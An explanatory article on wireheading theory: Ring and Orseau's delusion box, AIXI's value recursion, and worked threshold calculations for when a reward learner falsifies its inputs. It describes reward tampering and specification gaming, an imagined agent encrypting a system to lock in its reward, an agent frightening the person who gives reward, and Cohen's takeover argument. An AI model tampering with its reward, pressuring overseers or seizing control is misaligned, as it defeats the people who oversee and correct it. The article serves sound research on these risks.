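# Delusion boxes and wireheading in universal reinforcement learners

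## Universal agents and how they choose actions

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means getting the reward signal directly, without doing what the signal's designers wanted to reward. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera shows a clean floor could wirehead by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Universal reinforcement learners are idealised agents that start with no particular knowledge of their surroundings. They treat every world that a computer could simulate as a possibility and pick the actions that bring the most reward on average over those possibilities. Nobody can build such an agent, but its definition is exact and only a few lines long, so theorists can try to derive whether it would wirehead.

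In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code and asked whether various kinds of agents would accept an offer to modify themselves to their own detriment, which they called the Simpleton Gambit. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published the same year, they gave the agent a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its observations before they arrive, and then allowed the environment to overwrite the agent's code as well as read it. They objected that the usual theory places the agent outside the world it acts on, whereas any real agent is part of that world. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could. Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize that year.

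The word wireheading goes back to experiments on rats. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it did energetically and persistently. Rats will pursue such stimulation in preference to food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery in 1954. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2013) considers the delusion box a precise analogy for agents that receive a reward signal, because the agent's action makes the box raise the reward it observes, just as the rat's action sends current down the wire. For agents without a reward signal, the box is an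 extrapolation from the rat experiments.

### Worlds as programs

At each time step, the agent sends an action a to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation o. The history h is the record of all actions and observations so far, and it is the agent's only evidence about the environment. The length of the history is written |h|.

The agent's hypotheses about what produced its history are computer programs. Each program q takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, so each is a complete candidate for the environment. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it outputs exactly the observations in it. Suppose the agent has pressed a switch three times, and the light came on at the first and third presses but not the second. Every program that would have turned the light on at the second press is ruled out, and the agent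 no longer uses its predictions about later presses.

Before the first step, the agent assigns every program q a weight ρ(q), its prior belief that q is the true environment. The weights of all programs consistent with a history h sum to ρ(h), the prior probability of that history. As the history grows, ρ(h) never increases, because a program that is inconsistent with the history stays inconsistent. After history h and action a, the probability that the environment outputs o is ρ(o | ha), the fraction of ρ(h) that comes from programs that would output o.

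A single wrong prediction rules out a deterministic program for good, but a collection of all such programs still covers noisy environments. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a survey of the field, treats a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones. The collection can also include programs that contain chance themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. Under that program, the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Observations make programs of this sort gradually more or less probable instead of ruling them out at the first mismatch.

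### The value recursion

To turn beliefs into actions the agent needs two more ingredients. The utility function u assigns a number to every history, normally between 0 and 1. The horizon function w sets how much the utility at each future step counts. Ring and Orseau then define the agent's choice with three equations:

(1) aₜ = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha), where t = |h| + 1

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

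(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

Here ha is the history h with the action a added, and hao is ha with the reply o added. In equation (1), the agent chooses the action with the highest value and breaks ties by a fixed order. Equation (2) gives the value of an action as an average over all possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. Equation (3) gives the value of the resulting history as the weighted utility at that step plus the value of the best next action. That action's value comes from equation (2), so the two equations alternate, moving one step further into the future each time. The subscript t marks the moment of decision and stays fixed throughout the calculation. The values are still well defined because the weights w eventually fall to zero or shrink fast enough.

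Because of the maximum in equation (3), the agent evaluates an action on the assumption that it will act as well as possible later, given what it has learned by then. Information is therefore valuable because it can improve later choices. The equation also assumes that the same agent will make those choices, which is harmless only as long as nothing can alter the agent's code.

Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI is one way of filling in the blanks. Each observation consists of a reward r between 0 and 1 together with other information about the environment, and the utility of a history is simply the latest reward in it. In Ring and Orseau's version every reward up to a fixed number of steps ahead counts equally. The prior is

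ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|),

where |q| is the length of the program in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. (The programs are in a format where none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total from exceeding 1.) Theorists call this the universal prior, and it is a numerical form of the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation.

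Later authors often define the same agent in a different way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) combines all candidate environments into one "mixture environment", weighted by the prior, and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in that mixture, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. This definition makes it easier to see in what sense AIXI is optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Orseau, explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment.

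### A worked example

As an example, suppose an agent has only two candidate environments, q₁ and q₂, and two actions, left and right. The agent observes only its reward. Left gives a reward of 0.3 in both environments, while right gives 0 in q₁ and 1 in q₂. The program for q₂ is two bits longer than the one for q₁, so q₁ has four times the prior weight. Normalized, the weights are 0.8 for q₁ and 0.2 for q₂. The agent counts the rewards of the next two steps equally.

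If the agent goes left first, the reward is 0.3 under either program, so neither is ruled out and their weights don't change. At the second step, left is worth 0.3 and right is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent would go left again. The value of starting with left is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60.

Starting with right, there are two cases to average:

- With probability 0.8 the reward is 0. This eliminates q₂, the agent turns to left at the second step, and the total is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3.
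- With probability 0.2 the reward is 1. This eliminates q₁, the agent goes right again, and the total is 1 + 1 = 2.

The value of starting with right is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, so the agent goes right, even though right has the lower expected reward at the first step (0.2 against 0.3). The equations contain no bonus for curiosity. The agent tries the uncertain action because it can exploit a good result at the next step, and an agent that counted only one step would go left.

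The agent prefers right only narrowly, and this preference depends on the prior. If q₂ were three bits longer than q₁ instead of two, its weight would be one ninth, going right would be worth about 0.49, and the agent would go left. Program lengths depend in turn on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Theorists often set this aside because any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed size. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and this example suggests why, since one extra bit reverses the agent's decision.

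### Four agents

Equations (1) to (3) do not require utility to be a reward. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all use these equations and differ only in what they value and when. In the table, t is the time of the decision, k is the future step being evaluated, and m is a constant.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
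| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the agent reaches its goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t − k) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the observation, otherwise 0 | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 if k − t = m, otherwise 0 |

The reinforcement-learning agent is the one in the worked example, with m = 1. AIXI belongs to this kind.

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal at most once, and the factor 2^(t − k) halves the value of success with every step of delay, so the agent favors the shortest route. If its goal in the example were to observe a reward of 1, choosing right at the first step would be worth 0.2 and waiting until the second step to choose it would be worth 0.1, so the agent would go right immediately. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the observations o₁, o₂ and so on, up to the latest, so the agent's observations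 alone determine whether it has reached the goal.

The prediction-seeking agent succeeds when the next observation is the one it considered most probable, given its prior and history. Both programs output 0.3 when it goes left, so two steps left give two correct predictions. If it went right, it would predict 0 and be correct with probability 0.8. It would then know what to expect and predict the second observation correctly, for an expected total of 1.8 correct predictions. The agent therefore goes left and stays there.

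A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the weight of all the programs that the history has not yet eliminated. It therefore prefers observations that eliminate as much of this weight as possible. (These utilities are negative, although Ring and Orseau define utilities as lying between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to all of them would fix this without changing any decision.) The horizon picks out a single future step, so it matters how much the agent has learned by then, but not how early it learned it. In the example, suppose the agent looks one step ahead. Going left eliminates nothing and has a utility of −1. Going right leaves a weight of 0.8 with probability 0.8 and a weight of 0.2 with probability 0.2, for an expected utility of −(0.64 + 0.04) = −0.68. The agent goes right, and would do so whatever the rewards were, provided that the two programs disagreed about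 them.

All four utilities can be computed from the history and the prior. The actual state of the environment affects them only through the observations it causes. Whoever controls the observations therefore completely controls the utility of the first two agents, and the delusion box exploits this.

### Learning agents and optimal variants

The four agents described so far have to learn which environment they are in. Ring and Orseau also define an optimal variant of each, which knows the true environment from the start. They change only equation (2), replacing the prior ρ with a distribution μ that puts all its weight on the true program. They write Aρ for the learning agents and Aμ for the optimal ones.

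In the example, if the true environment is q₂, the learning reinforcement learner and its optimal variant both go right twice, for a total reward of 2. If it is q₁, the optimal variant goes left twice and collects 0.6, while the learner uses its first step to discover that going right gives no reward and ends with 0.3. The learner made no mistake given the information it had, but a description of the optimal variant's actions would be false of the learner's.

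Because of the restriction to equation (2), an optimal prediction-seeker plans with full knowledge of the environment but still makes its predictions from ρ, as if it knew only the history. If it also used its full knowledge to predict, it would never make an error in a deterministic environment and would have no reason to prefer one action over another. The optimal knowledge-seeker's name is slightly misleading, because it already knows which program is true. Its utility is still −ρ(h), so it seeks the observations that would teach the most to someone who started from the prior.

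The distinction matters because several of Ring and Orseau's 2011 claims cover only the optimal variants. These include the claims that a knowledge-seeker will not consistently use the delusion box and that a reinforcement learner with the box is equivalent to an agent whose sole aim is to survive. To extend these claims to learning agents, Ring and Orseau assume, without proof, that each learner will converge on its optimal variant in the long run.

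Theorists have established a weaker result for AIXI. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of agents of this family, reports Jan Leike's proof that AIXI learns, in the limit, the true value of the policy it is following. This does not mean that it learns which policy is best. In the two environments above, an agent that counts only the next step's reward goes left, receives 0.3, eliminates neither environment, and faces the same choice again with the same weights, so it goes left forever. Its estimate of the reward for going left is exactly right from the first step, but if the true environment is q₂, it forgoes a reward of 1 every time. A longer horizon fixes this particular case, as the calculation above showed, but Leike's result does not guarantee a fix in general.

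### An agent that no computer can run

AIXI is not computable. To weigh all programs, the agent would have to know what each one outputs, and no general method can determine whether a program that has not yet produced an output ever will. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* therefore presents AIXI more as a theory or formal definition than as an algorithm. Researchers have built computable approximations for far smaller classes of environments.

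Ring and Orseau explain in a footnote that they use the incomputable version because only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and this guarantee is useful for discussing the limits of computable agents. Orseau made a broader case in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that AIXI combines learning, planning, exploration and generalisation in one simple and precise definition, and that anyone who does not appreciate this "cannot seriously hope to tackle the AGI problem". That seems too strong. Genewein and colleagues think highly of the theory but concede that it has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield instructions for building an engine.

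The footnote's more modest reason is more convincing. When a real system cheats on its task, it may have been too limited to understand the task, and a more capable successor might do what its designers hoped. This explanation cannot apply to an agent with unlimited computation. If such an agent chooses to falsify its own observations, the cause must be its utility function, its horizon or its prior, and making it more intelligent will not help. It is harder to infer from this how a system with limited computation will behave, since it might never discover that it could falsify anything, or might have learned habits in training that no utility function describes.

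## The delusion box and why a reinforcement learner uses it

Ring and Orseau count as a delusion box any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify the inputs it receives from its environment. In their model the environment has two parts. The inner environment is the world in which the designers want the agent to work, and the box sits between that world and the agent. Each action has two parts as well:

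aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩

Here aᵉₜ is an ordinary action on the inner environment, such as driving forward, and dₜ is a program for the box. The inner environment responds to aᵉₜ with an observation oᵉₜ. The box runs dₜ on this observation, and the agent receives the result:

oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

Since the agent writes the program, it can turn any observation into any other.

Two more conditions complete the definition. The box starts out running the identity function, so an agent that never reprograms it sees exactly what the inner environment sends. The inner environment also cannot read the program, which Ring and Orseau assume for simplicity and to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings, so nothing in the world can react to the falsification itself. If a cleaning robot programs its box to show a spotless floor, its owner may notice that the floor is dirty but has no way to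 see the program.

Suppose the robot's observation consists of a camera picture and a reward for cleanliness, and the inner environment sends ⟨dirty floor, 0.2⟩. Under the identity function, the robot receives this observation unchanged. A program that sets the reward to 1 and keeps the picture delivers ⟨dirty floor, 1⟩. A program that ignores its input might deliver ⟨clean floor, 1⟩. A reinforcement learner assigns the last two observations the same utility, because its utility depends only on the reward.

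The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts. It has to learn from experience that some of its output changes its input. Similar opportunities exist in real games. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to maximise its score directly through ordinary game moves.

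A simpler model is enough if only the reward matters. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), an evaluator looks at the state of the world and issues a true reward, which passes through a "self-delusion function" before the agent sees it. In the paper's running example, a chess judge issues 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The identity function passes the judge's reward on unchanged, while a constant function that returns 1 gives the agent a reward of 1 whatever the result. The function is part of the state of the world, which suits an agent that tampers with a sensor once and leaves it that way. Ring and Orseau's agent instead chooses a program at every step, so it can go back to the identity at any step.

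### Three neighbouring problems

An agent can also get reward without the box, by editing its own code, pressuring the person who gives the reward, or exploiting a badly written reward function. These problems have different remedies.

The delusion box alters the agent's inputs without changing how the agent chooses actions. Ring and Orseau keep the agent's code fixed throughout their analysis of the box. When they later let the agent rewrite itself, they add a third component to the action that specifies the agent's next program. Everitt and Hutter likewise treat self-modification as a related problem and leave it to a companion paper. An agent that considers replacing its utility function judges the replacement by its current one, so it may well refuse. It has no such reason to refuse the box, which leaves the utility function unchanged and raises its value.

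In a setup that *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) analyses at length, a person gives the reward by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An agent that frightens this person into pressing thumbs-up has acted on the inner environment. The box still runs the identity function, and the reward signal is accurate because the person did press the button. The designers would hardly be happier with this agent than with one that used a box. But frightening the person is harder than using a box that nobody else can reach, because the person can resist, call for help or switch the agent off.

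Ring and Orseau first give an example of bad reward design. Designers who want a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot soon discovers that driving in circles is optimal. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes real cases from video games. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets while crashing into other boats. In RoadRunner, an agent preferred to get killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second one. Both games counted the points correctly, so the designers could have fixed the problem by writing a better reward. A better reward would not stop an agent from using the delusion box, because a program that outputs a constant 1 overrides even a perfect reward.

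Later authors classify the delusion box in slightly different ways, and the fit is not exact. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report places it among corruptions of the observation. Everitt and colleagues rename the problem "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for the reward function, the program that computes the reward. In both models the agent manipulates the reward by controlling this program's input. In Ring and Orseau's model the reward is already part of the observation, and the reinforcement learner can overwrite it directly, which is closer to what the 2018 report calls corruption of the reward signal. The report illustrates this kind of corruption with an imaginary program that works as a system administrator and finds a variable in the computer's memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. The program raises the variable far beyond the normal range and then encrypts the system with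 its own secret key so that nobody can lower it again, a step it would not need with Ring and Orseau's box.

The difference in models matters because an agent that can raise its reward only by falsifying the evidence its reward function uses will lose accurate information about the world if it relies on the same evidence. An agent that can overwrite the reward directly avoids this problem because it can leave the evidence intact.

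### A covered camera, a film and a drug

When the cleaning robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, we can describe the tape and photograph as a box with only two programs, the identity function while the lens is free and a constant function while it is covered. Everitt and Hutter give a similar example in their 2016 paper, in which someone looks into the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. They class this as a self-deluding action.

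The photograph does not fully meet Ring and Orseau's definition because it is an object in the room that the owner can see and remove, which gives the inner environment access to the "program". The photograph also helps the robot only if the reward depends on the picture. If the owner sends the reward over a separate radio link, a photograph of a clean floor does not affect the reward, which is all a reinforcement learner values.

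The line between covering a camera and looking elsewhere is harder to draw. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a surveillance agent that short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime, and a vacuum cleaner that points its sensors at the clean parts of the room so that it sees no dirt. They class the first agent's observations as corrupted and the second's as misleading. In Ring and Orseau's terms, turning a sensor is an ordinary action on the inner environment, and the picture of the clean corner is accurate. But a camera with a photograph taped over its lens also accurately records the light that reaches it, so calling the photograph a falsification assumes some view of what the camera was meant to show.

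Ring and Orseau avoid this difficulty by stipulating where the inner environment ends and the box begins. In a real robot, someone has to choose that boundary, and the choice depends on what the sensor is for. The agent's equations contain no such boundary. Ring and Orseau note in a caption that the inner environment and the box together form an environment like any other, with the special property that the agent can modify its inputs. For the agent, cleaning the floor and faking a clean floor are two courses of action with different expected rewards.

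The film example comes from Hibbard, who remarked in 2012 that watching a film on television would delude his observations. He would know, however, that films are make-believe, so what he saw would update his model of make-believe worlds and not his model of the real one. Watching the film counts as using a delusion box in the loose sense, because the viewer has chosen a source of input that shows him something other than his surroundings. It counts even though he knows it is a film, because the definition concerns inputs, not beliefs. In the strict sense it does not count, because the television is part of the room and he sees it correctly.

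Hibbard's film is harmless because of his motives. He cares about his dogs, who are out of sight in the kitchen, and no film can make them happier. An agent whose utility was the sight of happy dogs could satisfy itself completely with a film of them, even while knowing as well as Hibbard that it was a film. Despite its name, a delusion box only has to replace the agent's input and doesn't require the agent to believe anything false.

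Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the box with drug use. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) reports that rats pressed a lever for intravenous cocaine much as they did for electrical stimulation of the brain, and he lists amphetamines, opioids and nicotine as other drugs that act on the same reward centres. A drug that only raised the feeling of reward would correspond exactly to a program that sets the reward to 1.

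Unlike the box, real drugs can also impair reasoning and change what the user wants afterwards. In his 2013 note, Hibbard explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, using his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, both of which he values now. This is a sound reason to refuse to have one's motives altered, but it does not apply to the box, which leaves the utility function untouched. Most people's intuitions about addiction are probably shaped a good deal by these additional effects of drugs, so I would not rely on them to predict what an agent with a box will do.

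### Statement 1, premise by premise

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the delusion box to maximise its utility. Their argument takes only a few lines, but it needs five premises:

1. The reward is part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is the latest reward.
2. The agent can write a program that makes the box output a reward of 1 at every step.
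3. Without the box, the agent expects an average reward r̄ that is less than 1.
4. Using the box brings no later penalty. The agent's code cannot change and the agent cannot die, so it has nothing to lose.
5. The agent's probability P(DB) that its environment contains a delusion box is high enough.

How high is high enough? Take the best plan that uses the box. If the box exists, the plan earns 1 per step. If there is no box, the instructions meant for it achieve nothing, and the plan earns some unknown amount, which cannot be less than 0. Counting that amount as 0 gives a lower bound on the plan's average value per step:

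v(box) ≥ P(DB) · 1

Now take the best plan that leaves the box alone. In a world with a box it earns r̄. In a world without one, Ring and Orseau allow it the highest reward there is. This gives an upper bound:

v(no box) ≤ P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

The agent is certain to prefer the box if the lower bound for using it exceeds the upper bound for leaving it alone:

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)

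P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

(Ring and Orseau write the two bounds with strict inequalities. Hibbard's restatement of 2012 uses "at least" and "at most", as above, which is safer because a failed attempt might really earn 0. The threshold is the same.)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.667. The threshold rises to about 0.909 when the average is 0.9 and 0.990 when it is 0.99, so the better the agent is already doing, the surer it needs to be of the box. If r̄ were 1, the threshold would also be 1, and no probability could exceed it. An agent that already earned the full reward at every step would gain nothing from the box, so its rule for breaking ties would determine whether it used the box. Hibbard states that the average reward without the box is less than 1, while Ring and Orseau do not.

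Under the formula, a designer may be able to keep an agent from using the delusion box by giving it high rewards, but only while the agent is uncertain about the box. As P(DB) approaches 1, any average reward below 1 eventually becomes too low to prevent the agent from using it.

### Why a much lower probability can be enough

The threshold is a sufficient condition, and a pessimistic one, because both bounds are biased against the box. One assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing. The other assumes, implausibly, that an agent that earns 0.5 by honest work in a world with a box would earn a perfect 1 in a world without it.

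The following calculation is not in Ring and Orseau's paper, but it uses their setup with more ordinary numbers. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5 whether or not there is a box. Suppose also that a failed attempt to use the box still earns 0.4, since the agent can carry on working while it sends instructions to a device that isn't there. Using the box is then worth

P(DB) · 1 + (1 − P(DB)) · 0.4

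and this exceeds 0.5 as soon as P(DB) is greater than 1/6. The general bound asked for 2/3. If a failed attempt earns f, the agent prefers the box when P(DB) is greater than (r̄ − f)/(1 − f). The table compares this with the general bound, on the assumption that a failed attempt always costs 0.1.

| Average reward for honest work | Threshold from the general bound | Threshold if a failed attempt costs 0.1 |
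|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

For an agent that earns 0.99, the threshold hardly falls, because it would be risking a loss of 0.1 for a gain of 0.01.

These figures describe a single step. Over several steps, the threshold is much lower because the agent also learns from an attempt. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work, counts the next ten steps equally, and needs only one failure to know that there is no box. If there is a box, trying it at once gains 0.5 at each of ten steps, a total of 5. If there isn't, the agent loses 0.1 once and goes back to work. It should therefore try the box if P(DB) is greater than 0.1/5.1, or about 2 percent. Even the agent that earns 0.99 should try it if P(DB) is greater than 1/2.

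The ten-step figure depends on failed attempts losing little and being easy to recognise. If an attempt could wreck the robot, or if the agent had to search through millions of possible instructions to find the ones that worked, the loss would be much larger than 0.1. Still, I see no reason to treat 0.667 or 0.909 as the confidence level at which a reinforcement learner becomes dangerous, since it may start using the box at much lower confidence.

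Everitt and Hutter tested the comparison of values in a small simulation for their 2016 paper. Its 20 states combined five inner states with four delusion functions: the identity, a function that reversed the sign of the reward, one that always returned −3 and one that always returned 3. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3, and the reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the function returned 3. However, it could move to any state at will, and its model correctly described what each function did to the reward, so its equivalent of P(DB) was 1 from the start. The simulation confirms that such an agent prefers the box once it knows about it, but does not test whether the agent would discover the box.

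Statement 1 also doesn't specify what the agent does in the inner environment while the box is running. If the box always outputs 1 regardless of its input, and nothing can interfere with it, every action on the inner environment is equally good. The robot might stand still, clean the floor or knock over the furniture, and only the fixed tie-breaking order would determine which.

### Full reward without a false belief

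A reinforcement learner can use the delusion box without believing that it is doing well. It can write a program that changes only the reward and passes on the rest of the observation. The cleaning robot with such a program sees a dirty floor and a reward of 1. Its history also contains its own actions, including the programs it sent to the box, so it has the evidence it needs to work out where the reward came from.

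An agent using the delusion box can even keep track of the true reward. In their later discussion of self-modifying agents, Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the informative part of the observation can hold everything the inner environment sends. The agent then receives an altered reward of 1 along with the information that the unaltered reward was, say, 0.2. It does not act on the 0.2 because its utility function refers to the reward it receives, which is 1.

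Ring and Orseau note that the agent differs from someone on drugs because it keeps its capacity to reason and continues to receive information from the world. It also differs from someone in the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick put forward in 1974. Everitt and Hutter describe the machine as offering the most pleasant delusions but making a person useless to the real world. A reinforcement learner would enter it, as they say, but with a delusion box it can get the reward without giving up the real world. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off in this respect because they have to replace their observations.

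Better information will therefore not stop the agent from using the box. It could already know that its reward is fake, and its utility does not depend on that fact. Better reasoning will not stop it either. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that even a Gödel machine would use the box. A Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. This requirement protects the program against changes that reduce its utility, but using the box increases it.

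### How much Ring and Orseau proved

Ring and Orseau had good reason to call Statement 1 a statement and not a theorem. Hibbard accepts their conclusion but observes that the arguments look formal and are not complete proofs. For the reinforcement learner, the missing steps are mostly minor. Ring and Orseau do not derive their two bounds from the value recursion, and they leave the condition r̄ < 1 implicit.

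The argument also never defines when an environment program contains a delusion box. The inner environment and the box together form one program, which can be divided into parts in many ways, so P(DB) has no exact meaning without a definition. This gap is easy to avoid. Let p be the probability that a certain plan will bring a reward of 1 at every step, by whatever means. The plan is then worth at least p per step, and the agent will not choose any alternative worth less than that. This follows directly from the equations for the agent's choice and doesn't require a definition of a delusion box.

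Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report contains a related result, with formal support in an appendix. For an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, every history in which all the rewards are 1 is optimal because no sum of rewards can be larger. This holds whatever corruption produced the rewards. The result does not establish whether an agent would ever reach such a history.

Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments do not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs. The prior can be any assignment of probabilities to histories. Hibbard replaces the weighted collection of programs with the single most probable one, and notes that this does not affect the arguments either. So the objection that AIXI's prior is arbitrary or impossible to compute does not refute Statement 1.

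Hibbard's remark holds for every prior that lets P(DB) rise far enough, but not every prior does. If an agent's prior gave no weight to any environment with a delusion box, P(DB) would stay at 0 whatever the agent observed and never reach the threshold.

Once P(DB) is high, the reinforcement learner almost inevitably uses the box, and Ring and Orseau themselves say it does so "trivially". The substantial claim is that P(DB) gets that high. They do not argue for this in the text, but assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and arrived at whatever probability the argument needs.

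## Whether the agent would learn that the box exists

In a footnote, Ring and Orseau support their exploration premise by citing a proof technique from Orseau's earlier paper, *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). But that paper also gives good reason to doubt the premise, because the key to its proof that AIXI can behave suboptimally is that the agent eventually stops exploring.

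In a proof of this kind, the theorist picks an environment and lets the agent gather evidence there until some hypothesis is as probable as the argument requires. That shows how the agent behaves in some environments, which is all Ring and Orseau claim when they later apply the technique to a survival agent. Statement 1 is not explicitly limited to some environments. If it covers every world with a delusion box, the agent has to come across the evidence for the box through its own choices.

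### How much evidence the agent needs

Suppose the agent's prior odds that the box exists are 1 to 1,024. Under the universal prior, this means a program for the world with the box is ten bits longer than one for the same world without it.

Now suppose that each of the cleaning robot's actions contains a spare bit that affects neither its wheels nor its brushes. If there is a box, the bit determines whether one pixel at the edge of the picture is light or dark. If there isn't, the pixel is light or dark at random. A match between the bit and the pixel is certain with a box and has probability 1/2 without one, so every match doubles the odds:

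odds after n matches = 2ⁿ / 1,024

| Matches | Odds for a box | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 12 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |
| 14 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| 17 | 128 to 1 | 0.992 |

For an agent that earns 0.5 by honest work, Statement 1's threshold is 0.667. The agent reaches this threshold exactly after eleven matches and passes it after twelve. An agent that earns 0.9 needs fourteen matches to pass its threshold, and one that earns 0.99 needs seventeen. Almost doubling the honest reward, from 0.5 to 0.99, therefore adds only five observations before the agent is certain to prefer the box.

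A low prior is therefore not much of an obstacle if evidence keeps arriving. A box that took 100 extra bits to describe would need 102 matches to reach a probability of 0.8. Weaker evidence also works, but takes longer. If each observation were only 10 percent more likely with a box than without one, 80 observations would raise the probability of a box that took 10 extra bits to about 0.667.

But the robot has to vary the spare bit. If it always sends 0 and the pixel is always dark, a hypothesis that includes the box explains this no better than the hypothesis that the pixel is always dark, which is probably a shorter program.

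Would the agent deliberately try something new to find out? The example from the last section, in which a failed attempt costs 0.1 and a successful one raises the reward from 0.5 to 1, gives an idea. An agent that counts the next n steps should make an attempt at odds of 1 to 1,024 if

0.5n / 1,024 > 0.1

which means n must be at least 205. With a shorter horizon the agent leaves the box alone until other evidence has raised the odds. At ten steps, five matches are enough. Each additional bit in the description of the box doubles the horizon needed for an unprompted attempt, so at 30 bits the agent would have to look more than 200 million steps ahead. The number of matches needed grows by only one per bit. A fairly short-sighted agent could thus learn about an improbable box from evidence that comes its way, but it would hardly go looking for one.

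The robot also gives up nothing by varying a spare bit, so a very small chance of benefit would be reason enough to do it, provided that the agent saw no comparable chance of harm.

### Testing where the reward comes from

Everitt and colleagues argue that a capable agent would find the box, because people can see how tampering would bring reward and there is no principled reason why a future learning system designed to maximise reward could not see it too. It is plausible that such an agent could work this out, but the argument leaves open whether it would gather the evidence it needs.

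Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that the agent would learn that the box exists. Cohen explains their argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic display that shows a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

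The agent can explain its past rewards with what Cohen calls the distal model, in which the reward is the number on the display, or with the proximal model, in which it is the number the camera records. Both models fit the agent's history perfectly as long as nothing comes between the camera and the display. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

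The sheet of paper is a crude delusion box, much like the photograph taped over the robot's lens, and the agent discovers it by using it. One such test is much stronger evidence than twelve matching pixels because it rules out the distal model.

The argument also covers what the agent does afterwards, which in Cohen's view is to take over the world so that nobody can interfere with its reward. It has six assumptions:

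| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it fails, or who disputes it |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would | Alex Turner's objection, discussed below |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Turner's objection again; Cohen has also designed an agent that violates this assumption |
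| It has no overwhelming bias in favour of the distal model | Fails for a chess program, according to Cohen |
| Experiments cost it little | Fails for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| Its actions are varied enough to let it take control of its reward and keep it | Fails for an agent in a sealed room; the interviewer adds that attempts at world domination have failed before |
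| It can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win | The interviewer suggests that other AI systems might protect people; Cohen thinks the agent could win them over by offering them maximal reward too |

Statement 1 does not require the assumptions about taking control and beating opponents, because in Ring and Orseau's model nobody can interfere with the box.

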